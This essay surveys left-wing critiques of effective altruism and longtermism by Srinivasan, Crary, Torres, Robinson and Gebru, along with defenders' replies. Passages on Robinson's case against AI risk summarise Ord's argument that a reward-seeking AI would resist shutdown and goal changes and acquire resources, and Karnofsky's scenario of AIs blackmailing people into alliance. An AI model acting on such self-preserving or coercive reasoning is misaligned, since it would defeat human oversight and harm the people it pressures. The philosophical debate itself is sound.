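# Nathan J. Robinson and the left critics of longtermism: Srinivasan, Torres and Gebru

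## Effective altruism and its academic critics: Amia Srinivasan and Alice Crary

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the most effective ways to help others. Longtermism grew out of EA and holds that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time; strong versions make it the first priority. Critics on the political left have opposed both for years, and four of them also dispute the case for treating AI as a threat to human survival. *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, reviewed a leading EA book for the *London Review of Books*. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who once worked within the study of human extinction, has argued since 2021 that longtermism is dangerous. Nathan J. Robinson, who edits the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, attacks EA and longtermism from a socialist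 position. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harm AI systems already do, argues that EA and longtermism have helped drive the development of the technology their adherents fear.

### From charity to AI

EA began among philosophers at Oxford. As graduate students, William MacAskill and Toby Ord promised to give away most of their lifetime earnings, and in 2009 their charity, Giving What We Can, started asking other people to give at least a tenth of their income. In 2011 MacAskill set up 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, a defence of the movement, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) lists the four causes it has settled on: global health and development, animal welfare, global catastrophes (above all pandemics and AI), and the growth of EA itself. Many effective altruists are utilitarians, who hold that the right act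 is the one that produces the most well-being. Chappell describes EA as less demanding than utilitarianism, since a person can devote part of their life to it, keep the rest for family and other duties, and refuse to harm anyone along the way.

Longtermism came from the same circle. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary writes that Ord and MacAskill gave that name to the view, common at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that humanity may either destroy itself or reach a glorious future, and that threats to its survival therefore deserve priority. The institute's founder, Nick Bostrom, had supplied the central concept of existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential.

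Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that natural dangers such as asteroids are unlikely to wipe out humanity within a century, because humans have survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. Most of the risk must therefore come from new technology, including machine intelligence. The fear is that people would lose control of an AI far more capable than they are.

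How much weight to give such a fear depends on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand people is worth ten lives. Anyone who counts this way will take even an unlikely catastrophe seriously if it is big enough, and extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* argues more simply that a civilisation can solve its other problems only if it survives.

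### Srinivasan's review

Srinivasan reviewed MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, and she explains its method before she criticizes it. MacAskill takes his common measure of good from health economics. It is the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which equals one year in full health. On this scale a year with untreated AIDS counts as 0.5, a year with AIDS on antiretroviral drugs as 0.9 and a year of blindness as 0.4. If the drugs improve five years of a 40-year-old patient's life and then add five more, the gain is (0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5), or 6.5 QALYs. Curing a blind 20-year-old who then lives to 70 gains 0.6 × 50, or 30 QALYs, so it does more good by this measure. Srinivasan has doubts about the ratings. Dialysis patients rate their own lives at 0.56, people who do not need dialysis guess 0.39, and it is hard to know whom to believe.

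Two further steps turn the measure into advice. The first is to consider marginal value, or how much one more doctor, for example, would add. Britain has plenty of doctors, so one more adds little; in a very poor country, MacAskill estimates, one more adds about a hundred times as much. The second is to consider the counterfactual, or what would have happened anyway. A doctor in a poor country might save 300 lives over 40 years, but somebody else would probably have taken the job and saved most of them. A financier who spends those 40 years giving $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation, which by MacAskill's estimate saves a life for every $3,400, saves about 580 people whom nobody else would have saved. This is the case for earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary. MacAskill once argued that the harm a bank does made no moral difference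 to this choice, since another banker would have done it. By 2015, as Srinivasan reports, he and 80,000 Hours had retreated from that argument.

Srinivasan's central complaint is that MacAskill's arithmetic leaves out what she regards as the deep sources of global misery, among them debt, imperialism, war and the exploitation of labour. His book does not address them, and it uses the word "oppression" once. She writes that EA "doesn't try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with it", and so leaves the world as it is. This is the systemic change objection, which holds that EA treats the symptoms of poverty but not the political and economic system that causes it. Robinson later made a socialist version of this objection.

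Srinivasan concedes a good deal to EA. It favours whatever does the most good, so in principle it might support anti-capitalist revolution, and a radical could earn to give, as Engels did at a Manchester mill so that Marx could write. Halfway through MacAskill's book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in Uganda and Kenya. But she doubts that EA's method could ever lead effective altruists to revolution. MacAskill could value one Oxford student's run for Parliament at £8 million because he knew that about one in thirty politically ambitious students on the same course had become MPs, and he could guess at the resources an MP controls. Nobody has such figures for a society that does not yet exist. Srinivasan argues that the further EA moves into politics, the more it must rely on the common sense that everyone else uses.

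Her other main objection concerns what the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe", from which no one's interests matter more than anyone else's. Suppose a friend has just lost someone, and you could spend the next few hours consoling the friend or earning money for an effective charity. Utilitarianism recommends earning the money. A more moderate effective altruist would let you stay, provided you do enough good elsewhere. Srinivasan thinks this is also wrong, since the reason to stay is that your friend is in distress.

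MacAskill gives the example of a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistula, where he hugged patients. He later decided against giving to the hospital's main charitable backer because other charities would do more. He called it arbitrary that he had seen this suffering and not some other. Srinivasan answers that all our ties, including those to our families, begin arbitrarily and come to matter once we have built a life around them.

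Srinivasan's example of the hospital is stronger than her example of the friend. An effective altruist can accept everything she says about the friend, since EA on Chappell's account is one project within a life and includes no theory of friendship. The hospital is a harder case because EA is about where to give. But Srinivasan does not account for the people who would go without help if donors followed her argument. Chappell discusses a similar choice that the head of Oxfam GB defended, to school a few children in South Sudan, where it is expensive, when the same money would school more in Bangladesh. If the money could school 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan would leave 900 more children without schooling. Srinivasan is right that it is also unfair for the women in Addis Ababa to have a condition too costly to be "worth" funding. But somebody goes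 without help either way, and a chance visit is a poor way to decide who.

Jeff McMahan gives a more aggressive reply in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016). He asks why having my own life and projects would excuse me for not saving a stranger but not for killing her, when killing her would matter as much to my projects. Many philosophers would answer that killing is worse than failing to save, so his argument is less decisive than he suggests.

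### The sum with 10^52 lives in it

The title of the review comes from its pages on AI. In the summer of 2015 effective altruists held a conference at Google's headquarters, and by the account of a journalist who was there, talk of existential risk dominated much of it. The word "longtermism" was not yet in use, so Srinivasan attacks the idea without the name, by way of a calculation of Bostrom's. It starts from an estimate that the future could hold 10^52 lives, if humanity masters interstellar travel and the uploading of minds to computers. Allow only a 1% chance that the estimate is right. Then take an action that lowers existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20. The expected number of lives saved is

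10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30.

Srinivasan gives the result as a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people. That is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20, which is too small by a factor of ten billion. The error comes from Bostrom, who uses the same inputs and gives the same multiple. His more cautious example is correct. It assumes 10^16 future lives, all on Earth, and a risk reduction of one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8), which gives the hundred million lives he states. The error doesn't affect the dispute, since it only understates the conclusion that follows from his premises.

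Srinivasan thinks the size of the result counts against the method. By this calculation, a barely conceivable reduction in a hypothetical risk matters more than the lives of actual people, and this would hold for almost any probability one entered. She argues that such a calculation can give people exactly the answer they want. She is not surprised that EA was popular in Silicon Valley, where people could learn from it that their work was overwhelmingly important to humanity.

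Bostrom offers the priority on existential risk only as a rule of thumb, and says in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories of this kind. Defenders also deny that the real chances are small. Bostrom reports that estimates of 10–20% for the total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the matter, though he adds that they rest heavily on subjective judgment. If the risk is that high, the case for reducing it doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people. About eight billion people are alive today, so cutting the risk of their extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Chappell cites work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that reducing the risk of global catastrophe is probably worth the cost even for the sake of people already alive.

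This answers half of her objection. Even if the chance of disaster is 10%, a given donor may be able to do almost nothing to reduce it. Whether a research grant would lower it by even a hundredth of a percentage point depends on facts about AI and institutions, and neither Bostrom's paper nor Srinivasan's review offers evidence about this.

Srinivasan is inaccurate about the remedy. She writes that effective altruists' favoured solution is to put more money into AI research, so that humanitarian logic ends in spending more on computers. What they recommended was AI safety, meaning research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Funding that work is different from funding the development of advanced AI. She was closer to right about where some of the money would go, since the two kinds of spending were closely connected in practice.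 She names Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk as major funders of research on existential risk, and three months after her review Thiel and Musk were among the backers of OpenAI, a new laboratory that set out both to build advanced AI and to make it safe.

### Replies to the systemic change objection

In *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), posted on Slate Star Codex that same September, the blogger Scott Alexander called this objection one of the most common critiques of EA and used Srinivasan's review as the example. After reading the comments, he added a note that he was no longer sure he agreed with the first part of his answer.

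McMahan, a professor of moral philosophy at Oxford, accepts Srinivasan's description of EA as individualistic but denies that this is a fault. "I am neither a community nor a state," he writes; a person can decide only what that person will do, given what others will do. Someone could work on changing the state instead, but the chance of making a difference to anyone badly off may be much lower. He thinks it is best if some people give direct aid and others work on changing the state. He argues that condemning people who give direct aid is like condemning a doctor who treats the victims of a war for failing to remove the causes of war. He is also impatient with critics who disclose their own donations in parentheses, as Srinivasan had done with GiveDirectly.

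The analogy works against anyone who thinks aid is worthless until the system changes. Srinivasan does not say this, and her donation suggests she does not believe it. The analogy also assumes that treating the wounded does not prolong the war, but McMahan allows at the end of his article that aid may have a similar effect. He sees real force in the argument, made by economists such as Angus Deaton, that charities can undermine a state's own efforts and keep discontent low enough for a dictator to survive. This is an empirical version of the systemic change objection, and McMahan tells effective altruists not to ignore it.

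Brian Berkey, who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, expanded McMahan's argument in a 2018 paper, *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*. He concludes that no version of the objection is both plausible and inconsistent with EA's core commitments. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said that much depends on the probability of success. If millions of people were already working together to reform the world economy, joining them might well do more good than buying bed nets. Berkey thinks that political work and giving may both be obligatory. He is puzzled by people who would vote for a steep tax rise to help the poor but see no duty to give the same money voluntarily.

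Chappell turns this into a dilemma. If the evidence favours working for systemic change, EA recommends it; if not, the critic has no ground for preferring it. Someone who cannot even roughly estimate what a revolution would bring has little reason to start one.

This argument is hard to fault logically, but it protects EA's principles by moving the dispute to its practice. In *Effective altruism and systemic change*, Broi (2019) suggests that critics examine the working assumptions of EA researchers, such as the assumption that each further dollar given to a cause does less good than the one before. That assumption often fails in politics, where a bill one vote short of a majority achieves nothing and the last vote is worth more than all the earlier ones. Chappell replies that large EA funders would pay for systemic change if shown compelling evidence. This is a prediction, though Srinivasan's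 own remark that effective altruists had taken up advocacy on factory farming and immigration lends it some support.

### Crary's answer

Crary, who teaches at the New School in New York, thinks that such replies underestimate the problem. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Crary 2021) begins with the complaint that EA favours effects that are quick and easy to measure, and so neglects coordinated efforts to change the structures that cause suffering. EA could answer that complaint by measuring better, but Crary adds a philosophical claim, which she takes from a group of women at Oxford in the mid-twentieth century, including Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. On this view, values are part of the world, but only someone with the right sensitivities can see them. An observer who sets aside every particular standpoint loses sight of what matters, without gaining a fairer view. There is therefore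 no neutral total for "the most good" to refer to. Crary denies that I bring about a morally worse result when I give one person what I owe them, as justice requires, and other people's welfare suffers for it.

Crary combines the two claims into what she calls the composite critique. She argues that recognising an injustice requires knowing its history and listening to the people who suffer it. A movement that tries to reason from no standpoint cannot do this, so it cannot judge the struggle against injustice, whatever new metrics it adopts.

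Crary's test case is Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA group that rates animal charities. In 2019 it gave its two highest ratings to nine organisations. At least eight worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. Groups whose work is harder to count, such as vegan organisations that go through churches and local markets in Black and Brown neighbourhoods, tend to lose out. She calls EA a "textbook case of moral corruption" because it draws its money from an economic system that it declines to question.

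Crary's argument does not support so strong a verdict. She grants that the welfare reforms can lessen the pain of many animals, and that they might either hasten the end of factory farming or help to perpetuate it. Which of these happens is a question of cause and effect, and rejecting the language of effects does not settle it. Chappell similarly argues that, since effective altruists attempt rough estimates of how bad the loss of humanity's whole future would be, anyone who holds that the harms of racism cannot be estimated at all owes a reason. Crary's reason is that social movements try to change a society's norms through unpredictable politics, which is nothing like handing out a bed net. That may be so, but a donor with a thousand dollars and two anti-racist groups to consider still has to choose between them.

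Chappell's defence also has a gap, because he defends EA's ideas but sets aside the question of what the movement does as sociology. In a 2023 foreword to a collection of critical essays that Crary co-edited, Srinivasan identified that question as the concern of political critique, which examines a movement's effects and the people it empowers. Chappell answers with his own estimate of effects, arguing that a critic who talks one person out of giving $50,000 a year to the charities ranked highest by the evaluator GiveWell is responsible for about ten deaths a year. That figure covers only the charities' direct effects, whereas the economists who impressed McMahan were worried about the indirect ones.

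In her 2023 essay, Crary extended her argument to longtermism. Longtermists typically hold that every additional happy life makes the world better, so extinction would mean the loss of trillions of happy lives. Many people feel instead that how well people live matters, regardless of how many there are. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. Crary takes neither side. She argues that the question of whether additional lives make the world better arises only for someone who looks at humanity from outside, and that rejecting the question also means rejecting the calculations longtermists base on it.

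Chappell thinks the question needs an answer because, on the neutral view, a flourishing future is no better than a lifeless rock. He adds that one can give extra weight to people who already exist and still think extinction very bad. Crary's argument also does not affect some reasons for caring about humanity's future that need no view from outside. Bostrom mentions several, including the philosopher Robert Adams's idea of humanity's future as a shared project and a duty to pass on what earlier generations left.

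Crary's criticism of longtermists' priorities is stronger. Ord and MacAskill rank AI and engineered pathogens above climate change because they think these are more likely to kill everyone. Crary objects that this ranking makes light of a disaster that is already killing and displacing people, most of them from groups that have long suffered injustice. She suspects that longtermists rank AI higher because it looks like a problem their own tools could solve. That may be true of some donors, but it doesn't affect how dangerous AI is. She describes the threat as AI "unaligned with liberal values", whereas the usual worry is about systems that pursue goals nobody intended and that nobody can stop. She does not examine the case for that worry, so her essay gives readers who already think the risk is substantial no reason to lower their estimate.

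Independently of that estimate, Crary objects that wealthy foundations enjoy tax exemptions and shape public life without answering to voters. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was one of the movement's biggest funders until it went bankrupt in November 2022. Its head, Sam Bankman-Fried, had heard the case for earning to give from MacAskill. Crary calls the suspected fraud a sideshow because she would object to the same programme even if all the money were honestly obtained. She refers readers to Torres for the warning that counting trillions of future people in a moral calculation could excuse almost any means.

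## The essays of Émile P. Torres and Nathan J. Robinson, 2021–2023

Torres says they belonged to the longtermist movement from 2009 to 2019, and they spent several months as a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2021 they published two essays against longtermism, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* in *Current Affairs* in July and *Against longtermism* in the online magazine *Aeon* in October. Torres argues that terrible conclusions follow from the longtermists' answer to their question about additional lives, whereas Crary rejects the question itself.

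### If lost potential is what counts

Torres opens the July essay with a remark by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had said that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself until nothing can stop it. Torres agrees that such a scenario is unlikely, but objects to how little weight longtermists can then give to the famines, floods and wars that ordinary climate change will bring.

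Longtermists define an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's potential. Torres takes that potential to mean settling the universe, replacing humanity with a superior "posthuman" species and running vast numbers of happy digital people on computers. Bostrom once estimated that there could be 10^58 of these digital people. Compared with the loss of that potential, a disaster that kills billions but leaves survivors able to rebuild looks small. Bostrom wrote that even the worst catastrophes of history, in which Torres includes the two world wars, are "mere ripples" in the big picture. He called the breakdown of global civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

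Poverty becomes a lower priority in the same way. Torres imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001% of the 10^23 people who might live if humanity settled the nearby galaxies. That percentage is a fraction of 10^-13, so the second option benefits 10^10 people, or ten billion, which is ten times as many as the first. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill write that one can often ignore an action's effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, except to break ties. They also estimate that $100 spent on the safety of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) does as much good as saving a trillion lives, if 10^24 people are still to come. For that to be true, each $100 must lower the risk of losing those people by 10^12 / 10^24, or one part in a trillion, which is too small a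 change for anyone to detect.

Nick Beckstead, who later oversaw grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country may do more for the far future, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. He now found it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.

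Torres's gravest charge is that this reasoning could excuse atrocities. A leader who believed that a minute reduction in the risk of extinction was worth billions of lives might sacrifice billions of people to achieve it. Torres takes this worry from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, and adds that Bostrom wants to keep preemptive violence and global surveillance as options. Torres acknowledges that some longtermists want limits on what people may do for the sake of the future. In the *Aeon* essay, Torres also argues that longtermism defeats itself, because the technology needed to reach the future it envisions is more likely to kill humanity than to save it.

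### The missing words

The main reply, Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, before the end of the year. Balwit accuses Torres of selective quotation. Torres quotes Bostrom as making the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three, and four", but omits the start of the sentence, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was working out what a utilitarian ought to conclude, and Balwit says he is not a utilitarian himself. Torres also ends the quotation about the massacre and the misstep too early, leaving out the next line, where Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should view both extinction and the collapse of civilisation as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

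Balwit is right about both passages. The first cut is worse because it turns a claim about what utilitarians should do into a statement of Bostrom's own beliefs. But restoring the words changes less than Balwit suggests, because Bostrom himself argues for giving priority to existential risk in his 2013 paper. He also warns there against frittering altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", a phrase Torres quotes. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired EA, called this harsh language to use about donations to the global poor. Haydn Belfield, another defender of longtermism, conceded more than Balwit did. In *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a reply to a short book by Torres, Belfield grants that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argues that newer versions of longtermism, such as Ord's, escape them.

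Balwit's defence of Beckstead only partly succeeds. Beckstead thinks all lives have the same value in themselves, and as a graduate student on about $20,000 a year he gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty. This is to his credit, but it doesn't show that his argument is harmless. Balwit's point about the phrase "other things being equal" is stronger. Other things are not equal, because a donor can save a life far more cheaply in a poor country. But if the far future matters as much as Beckstead argues, a difference in long-run effects could outweigh any difference in cost, and nobody knows how large those effects are.

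Balwit points out that philanthropists were spending $5–9 billion a year on climate change, and governments and companies hundreds of billions more, while longtermist causes received about $200 million. Longtermists ask where the next dollar would do the most good, and Balwit thinks almost all of them would want society as a whole to spend much more on the climate. This is a good answer to the charge that longtermists don't care about climate change. It doesn't change the ranking Torres described, although that ranking now rests partly on how much others already spend.

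Balwit points out that longtermists have themselves raised the danger of atrocities. They have written about "fanaticism", letting a tiny chance of enormous value override everything else, and several of their organisations publish warnings against doing harm for a good cause. Balwit adds that longtermists are in practice "unusually careful not to cause harm". Häggström supports longtermism and resents the use Torres made of his remark, but his worry is no less serious for that, and later longtermists may be less careful. Torres, however, had no example of a longtermist who had committed an atrocity. Many moral theories permit something dreadful in some imaginable case, so the danger they pose depends a good deal on what else their believers hold.

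Some readers commented that Balwit's *Response* missed things. One pointed out that Torres had called EA utilitarian "at least in practice" and had never said that every longtermist was a utilitarian. Another disliked Torres's tone but thought one of their objections was "actually very strong", namely that saving someone's life plainly matters more than creating an extra person. Balwit had answered that all theories about the value of additional people have strange implications, which is true but is no reason to prefer the theory that makes extinction matter most.

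### Robinson's socialist alternative

*Current Affairs* published Robinson's *Defective Altruism* in September 2022. Robinson first heard about EA around 2013 and thought it made sense to check whether charities achieve anything. He was put off when he heard a graduate student tell a law student to earn to give at a corporate firm instead of becoming a public defender.

Robinson's alternative to earning to give is taxation. He says that "taking rich people's money by force and spending it" would do far more than having a few well-meaning people spend 30 years on Wall Street. He mocks the seven-step plan at the end of Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, whose only political step is asking one's representatives to direct foreign aid to the world's poorest people.

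A tax on the rich would raise more than a few bankers' donations. But the law student could only choose between a salary and campaigning for such a tax. The campaign might fail, and Robinson doesn't discuss the odds. Governments also spend most of their revenue at home, so a new tax would pay for few bed nets unless someone also changed the aid budget, as Singer calls for in his sixth step.

Robinson is more persuasive about the jobs EA was prepared to defend. MacAskill had defended working for petrochemical companies, as well as banks, on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do the same harm. He called working as a concentration camp guard "reprehensible", but working for an arms or oil company only "morally controversial". Robinson asks how one tells the two apart, since the argument about replacements applies equally to both. MacAskill can reply that some acts are wrong even if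 someone else would do them, but he then needs to explain why contributing to deaths through oil or arms is not one of them.

Robinson next argues that EA is individualist. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* ends with four suggestions: give regularly, plan how to bring EA into your life, join the community and tell others about it. Neither this book nor Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* mentions organising drives such as Fight for 15, the American campaign for a $15 minimum wage. 80,000 Hours advises against popular causes, reasoning that others will already have taken the best opportunities. Robinson objects that this steers people toward whatever makes the most of one person's contribution and away from what many could achieve together.

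Robinson knows the standard reply and agrees with it. Berkey had argued that anyone who thinks political movements do more good is already reasoning like an effective altruist, and Robinson even says he believes replacing capitalism is the best way to maximise human flourishing. But he is criticising "the actually-existing Effective Altruism movement", whose leading authors, he says, know little about politics and aren't much interested in it. Two popular books and a careers site are reasonable evidence of what the leaders were recommending, but weaker evidence that EA could not recommend anything else.

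Robinson then goes through the problems that 80,000 Hours ranked highest. AI came first, followed by research into priorities, building EA and preventing pandemics. Nuclear security and extreme climate change were in a lower group. Robinson calls building EA a "moral pyramid scheme", in which people do good by recruiting people to recruit people. He credits 80,000 Hours with warning about pandemics long before COVID-19, but complains that it cared most about a pandemic that could kill everyone and said little about whether poor people would get the same care as rich ones.

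80,000 Hours says that climate change receives more than $640 billion a year and is less neglected than other problems. Robinson replies sarcastically that other people clearly have it under control. The site's claim was about how much one more person could add, not whether the problem was under control, and Robinson offers no estimate of his own. He also says that the site gets the climate science wrong, without saying where.

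This dispute stems from a disagreement about extinction itself. Robinson writes, "Let the manatees have the planet, I say!" He cares more about existing people having good lives than about humanity going on forever. This is a coherent view, and someone who holds it has no reason to count trillions of unborn people. But an event that killed everyone would also kill the people he cares about, so he should still give high priority to a serious chance of one within their lifetimes.

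His own proposal is that "there's already a form of effective altruism, and it's called socialism". He argues that socialists have long worked for a better world and that their movement is open to everyone, especially those whom capitalism has harmed. He does not test socialism the way GiveWell tested charities, though he approved of that testing. The same month, however, the socialist magazine *Jacobin* ran Garrison Lovely's *The socialist case for longtermism*, which holds that longtermism is perfectly compatible with a socialist worldview.

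### Robinson's case against AI risk

Robinson admits he finds it hard to present the argument for AI risk fairly because he thinks it so stupid. As he tells it, computers keep getting more powerful until they match human intelligence, then improve themselves until they can outwit us. If we have programmed them badly, we will be unable to stop them. He points out that the argument's proponents spend more effort showing what a superintelligent machine could do than showing that one is possible.

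People who warn about superintelligence often compare AI with nuclear weapons, which the world would have been better off controlling before anyone built one. Robinson thinks the comparison weakens their case. Early physicists disagreed about whether a bomb was feasible, but those who thought it was could explain how one might work, and nobody could do this for superintelligence. He cites the computer scientist Erik J. Larson, who says that theories of "mind power" emerging from technology cannot be tested. 80,000 Hours had argued that a powerful enough computer should be able to simulate a human brain, and Robinson replies that we would first have to understand the brain far better than we do. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who had turned from global poverty to AI, proposed imagining a brain whose neurons are all replaced by digital ones. Robinson says this assumes what it is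 meant to prove, that a machine can do everything a neuron does.

Robinson is right that the thought experiment proves little, but the nuclear comparison helps him less. Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when nobody knew of an element that could sustain one, and he had his patent kept secret because he feared a bomb. He did have a mechanism, as Robinson's argument requires, but he would have been foolish to wait for a complete design before worrying. AI developers also tend to build first and explain later. Robinson was delighted by an image generator that drew him cars in the style of the architect Antoni Gaudí, but its makers had no theory of art or vision that predicted it could. The lack of an explanation was therefore weak evidence about what such systems would do next.

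His second complaint is that people who cannot explain how the technology would come about make up a probability, perhaps 2%, and ask whether we want to take the chance. Torres quotes Ord's estimates of one in ten for an existential catastrophe from AI and one in a thousand for one from climate change. These are judgments rather than measurements, so the difference between them is not a finding. But a person who decides to do nothing about AI is also making a judgment, that the risk is too small to bother with, and that judgment needs support too.

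Robinson also calls the scenarios "dystopian fiction". He quotes Karnofsky on AIs that recruit human allies through blackmail and promises, and a passage by Ord that is actually an argument. Ord supposes a highly intelligent system that single-mindedly seeks reward. It would get less reward if it were switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even without fear or an urge to survive. For the same reason it would resist changes to its goals and try to acquire resources. Robinson could have replied that nobody will build a system with such a single aim, or that it would be unable to resist. Instead he says that pocket calculators do not turn on us when they get better at maths, and that a realistic portrait does not climb out of its frame, but neither of those acts on the world. Elsewhere in the essay he warns about drone swarms that can select and destroy a target, so he already accepts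 that software can act dangerously.

Robinson thinks the worst effect of talk about AI causing extinction is that it draws attention and money away from harms that AI does now. He lists fake images and videos, dangerous weapons that ordinary people could make, and artists and designers losing their jobs, and he thinks the outcome will depend on the political system we live under. These worries were sensible in 2022, but he doesn't show that anyone working on extinction risk would otherwise have worked on them, or that fearing extinction stops newspaper readers from fearing the other harms.

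### What Robinson took from Torres and Gebru

Robinson cites Torres throughout and takes from them the account of what longtermism adds to ordinary concern for the future, Bostrom's remark about "feel-good projects", the dismissal of climate change, and a passage on the movement's lack of diversity. He is more careful than Torres about Bostrom's list of priorities, which he says holds "on the basic utilitarian framework". He handles Beckstead less carefully, quoting the conclusion about rich and poor countries but attributing it only to a prominent effective altruist and omitting the economic reason, which Torres had given in full. He relies on an essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel for the claim that utilitarianism has rotted EA's core.

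Robinson relies on Gebru for support on AI. When he mocked EA's fear of a "superintelligent computer monster", she replied, as someone who works on the threats of AI, "you are correct and what they're selling is bullshit". Robinson calls this "helpful confirmation". Gebru had co-led Google's ethical AI team, so her opinion counts for more than a magazine editor's, but it is still one expert's opinion. A few paragraphs earlier, Robinson names *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell, also a well-known computer scientist, argues that the danger is real. If expertise settles the matter, Robinson needed to explain why he accepts Gebru's view over Russell's.

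Robinson does not name Srinivasan, although her systemic change objection is close to his. Both also report taking the 80,000 Hours careers quiz and being told to become consultants. This may be a coincidence, since the quiz was an obvious source for anyone looking for a joke about EA. The emphasis on taxation, the mention of manatees and the case for socialism as a rival to EA are Robinson's own.

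Effective altruists were mostly unimpressed. The philosophy student who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog wrote a rebuttal, and one reader on the EA Forum saw only the usual objections to utilitarianism and misunderstandings of economics. The Forum post *Defective Altruism article in Current Affairs Magazine* called the essay a polemic with "the usual out-of-context quotes", but took two of its points seriously. One was that ranking climate change low "isn't a good look" for a movement that wants to grow, especially in countries such as India, where people already face floods and failed crops. The other was the complaint that EA is a movement of white men. The post answered with figures from an AI safety course, where half of the technical group and a fifth of the governance group were not white, though two groups are too few to settle the question. In December the Data Ethics Club, a discussion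 group, invited members of Bristol's effective altruism society to debate the essay, and Huw Day (2022) wrote up the meeting with the help of ChatGPT.

### FTX and the 2023 interview

One of Robinson's examples of earning to give was Sam Bankman-Fried, whom 80,000 Hours had profiled favourably. Robinson described FTX as a business that helped people commit fraud. When FTX collapsed two months later, he added a note to the essay saying that Bankman-Fried had reportedly lost 94% of his wealth in a day. In *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk writes that Bankman-Fried had misappropriated much of his customers' cash. Mounk thinks the damage to EA was so great partly because many of its intellectual leaders were close friends of Bankman-Fried and most of its core institutions had come to depend on his money.

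This supported the judgment of Robinson, who had distrusted Bankman-Fried while the movement was celebrating him. It also counts against Balwit's assurance that longtermists are unusually careful, since Bankman-Fried was one of their biggest donors. It is less clear whether it supports Torres's warning about true believers. Mounk reports that Bankman-Fried spent enormous sums on luxuries while professing modesty. Ordinary greed explains that spending better than longtermism does, since luxuries do nothing for future generations.

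Robinson interviewed Torres for his magazine's podcast in 2023, and *Current Affairs* printed the conversation as *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*. Robinson began by worrying that he and Torres agreed "for the most part". He called himself a "lowercase effective altruist", who wants to help others and do it well, and repeated that taxing everyone on Wall Street is better than going to work there. Torres praised Robinson's essay and its case for socialism. Torres also conceded that a number of longtermists do give money to relieve global poverty, which the 2021 essays had made easy to forget, but said the danger is in what the ideology implies if people take it seriously.

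Near the end of the conversation, Robinson raised the best objection to the case he and Torres had made. A longtermist could reply that they had shown where the premises lead without showing what is wrong with them. Torres answered that we are clueless about what the world will be like in a million years, so we should work on problems we understand, such as poverty and climate change. Torres also said it is implausible that it would be a terrible loss if future people were never born, and that utilitarians believe this because they treat people as containers for well-being.

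Cluelessness is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for the galaxy, but a weaker reason to ignore extinction, because extinction's main long-run effect is easy to predict. The point about non-birth restates the intuition of neutrality, which many philosophers share. But Torres had just said that a nuclear war that ended humanity would be bad for two reasons, the first being that eight billion people would die horribly. Neither cluelessness nor the point about non-birth removes that reason, and it would apply to AI as well if the danger were real.

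Robinson suggested a simpler solution, in which this generation would deal with its own urgent problems and longtermists could look at the distant ones in a few generations. "I totally agree," Torres replied. In 2021, though, Torres had written that we should care equally about people whenever they exist, even a couple of billion years from now. Robinson questioned that view in a footnote to his essay, saying that we owe more to our neighbours and fellow citizens. His plan also works only for disasters that can be left to later generations, and the people he was criticising thought that AI might not be one of them.

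## Timnit Gebru and the TESCREAL argument, 2022–2024

Timnit Gebru, whose approval Robinson had quoted, became known for a 2018 study of facial recognition software. The Swaddle reports that the software misidentified dark-skinned women 35% of the time and made almost no mistakes with white men. Gebru later co-led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and later powered ChatGPT. They warned that these models use a lot of energy, pick up prejudice from text that nobody has checked, and write so fluently that readers credit them with understanding.

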